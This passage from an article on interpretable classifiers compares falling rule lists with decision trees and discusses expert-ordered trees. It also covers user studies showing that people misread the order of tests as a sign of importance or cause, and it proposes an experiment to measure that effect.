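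This list gets two of the fourteen mornings wrong, while Quinlan's tree gets none. A longer falling list can match the tree: overcast, then sunny with normal humidity, then rain without wind, all at 100%, and everything else at 0%. But the order of the first three rules is arbitrary again, because their groups have equal risks.

On real data, the loss in accuracy can be small. In Wang and Rudin's own test on hospital readmissions, a falling rule list ranked patients about as well as a random forest did. For ordered lists in general, *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* compares lists with trees on 13 datasets, where both can pass difficult cases to a black-box model. It reports no evidence of a difference in accuracy when both methods were carefully tuned and handled the same share of cases themselves.

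### Making a tree follow an expert's order

If doctors always check certain things first, a user can make a learner do the same by specifying which tests may come first. The learner then uses information gain to choose only among those tests.

Suppose an experienced forecaster wants to test humidity first when classifying Saturday mornings. The smallest tree that does this and makes the same decisions as Quinlan's has eight leaves instead of five, and needs an average of 2.36 tests per morning instead of 1.71. If each path is limited to two tests, the humidity-first tree gets two of the fourteen mornings wrong. Whether a familiar order is worth a larger tree or more errors depends on who uses the tree. The forecaster may also have a reason that isn't in the data, such as humidity being the cheapest to measure.

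When several trees of the same size make the same decisions, a hospital could pick the one whose order of tests is closest to its doctors' routine. With the coronary care tree, it could check for the five warning signs before chest pain if its staff already worked that way.

A later version of TREPAN uses expert knowledge more loosely, drawing on an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field, while it grows a surrogate tree. Its developers found that this made the trees easier to understand. For *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, researchers trained people to use various trees to spot suspected cancer, then built a model that predicts from a tree's characteristics how well people will understand it. Choosing trees with this model improved both understanding and classification in a second test, on Crohn's disease. Both methods can change which features a tree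 uses, so their success doesn't show that a more familiar order helped.

### From a procedure to a story

The best argument for showing people a classifier's order of tests is that they can follow it themselves. A nurse can work through three questions without a computer, and a colleague can check afterwards whether the nurse followed them. The chains of questions in information pursuit offer some of the same benefit. The high classification scores in Piltaver and colleagues' survey support using small trees this way.

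People also infer from the order how important each feature is. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two surrogate trees for mushrooms. It recommends the larger one partly because that tree shows the major features, on the grounds that features near the root are more important than those near the leaves. If researchers who develop such methods make this inference, other readers probably will too.

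Some of the students whom Bin Rawshan and colleagues interviewed also relied on the root when asked to change one feature so that the network would give a different answer. They moved the root feature across its threshold because that was easy to remember. This would often fail in Quinlan's tree. For example, a sunny, humid morning is unsuitable, and changing "sunny" to "rain" makes it suitable only if there is no wind.

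In the main experiment, people who had seen trees managed to change the network's answer about wine 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those who had seen weights. The surrogate tree's thresholds were apparently a poor match for the network's own boundaries, so the lower rate can't be due only to how people read the order of tests.

The order of a tree's tests describes how it reaches a prediction, but people may mistake it for a claim about causes. A patient who reads that a tree tests blood pressure first may conclude that lowering it would do the most good, even though lowering it could change the prediction without changing the disease. Explanations that are easy to understand may encourage such mistakes. In an online experiment with 200 people, some of the explanations that were easiest to understand were also highly prone to misinterpretation.

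An experiment could measure how much of this comes from the order. Half of the participants would get the tree for "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" that starts with X<sub>1</sub>, and half would get the one that starts with X<sub>2</sub>. Both trees have three leaves, so neither would be easier. The features would have invented names, so that nobody had prior beliefs about them. Participants would classify some cases and then say which feature matters more. The correct answer is "neither" if the features are equally often true. If each group tended to name the feature at the root of its own tree, the order would be the cause.

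The participants should be able to see the tree while they answer. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), which studies the order of explanations for recommendations, removed the explanation before asking its comprehension questions, so the scores reflect memory as well as understanding. Removing a tree would matter a great deal, because people in the wine and mushroom experiment did much worse from memory.
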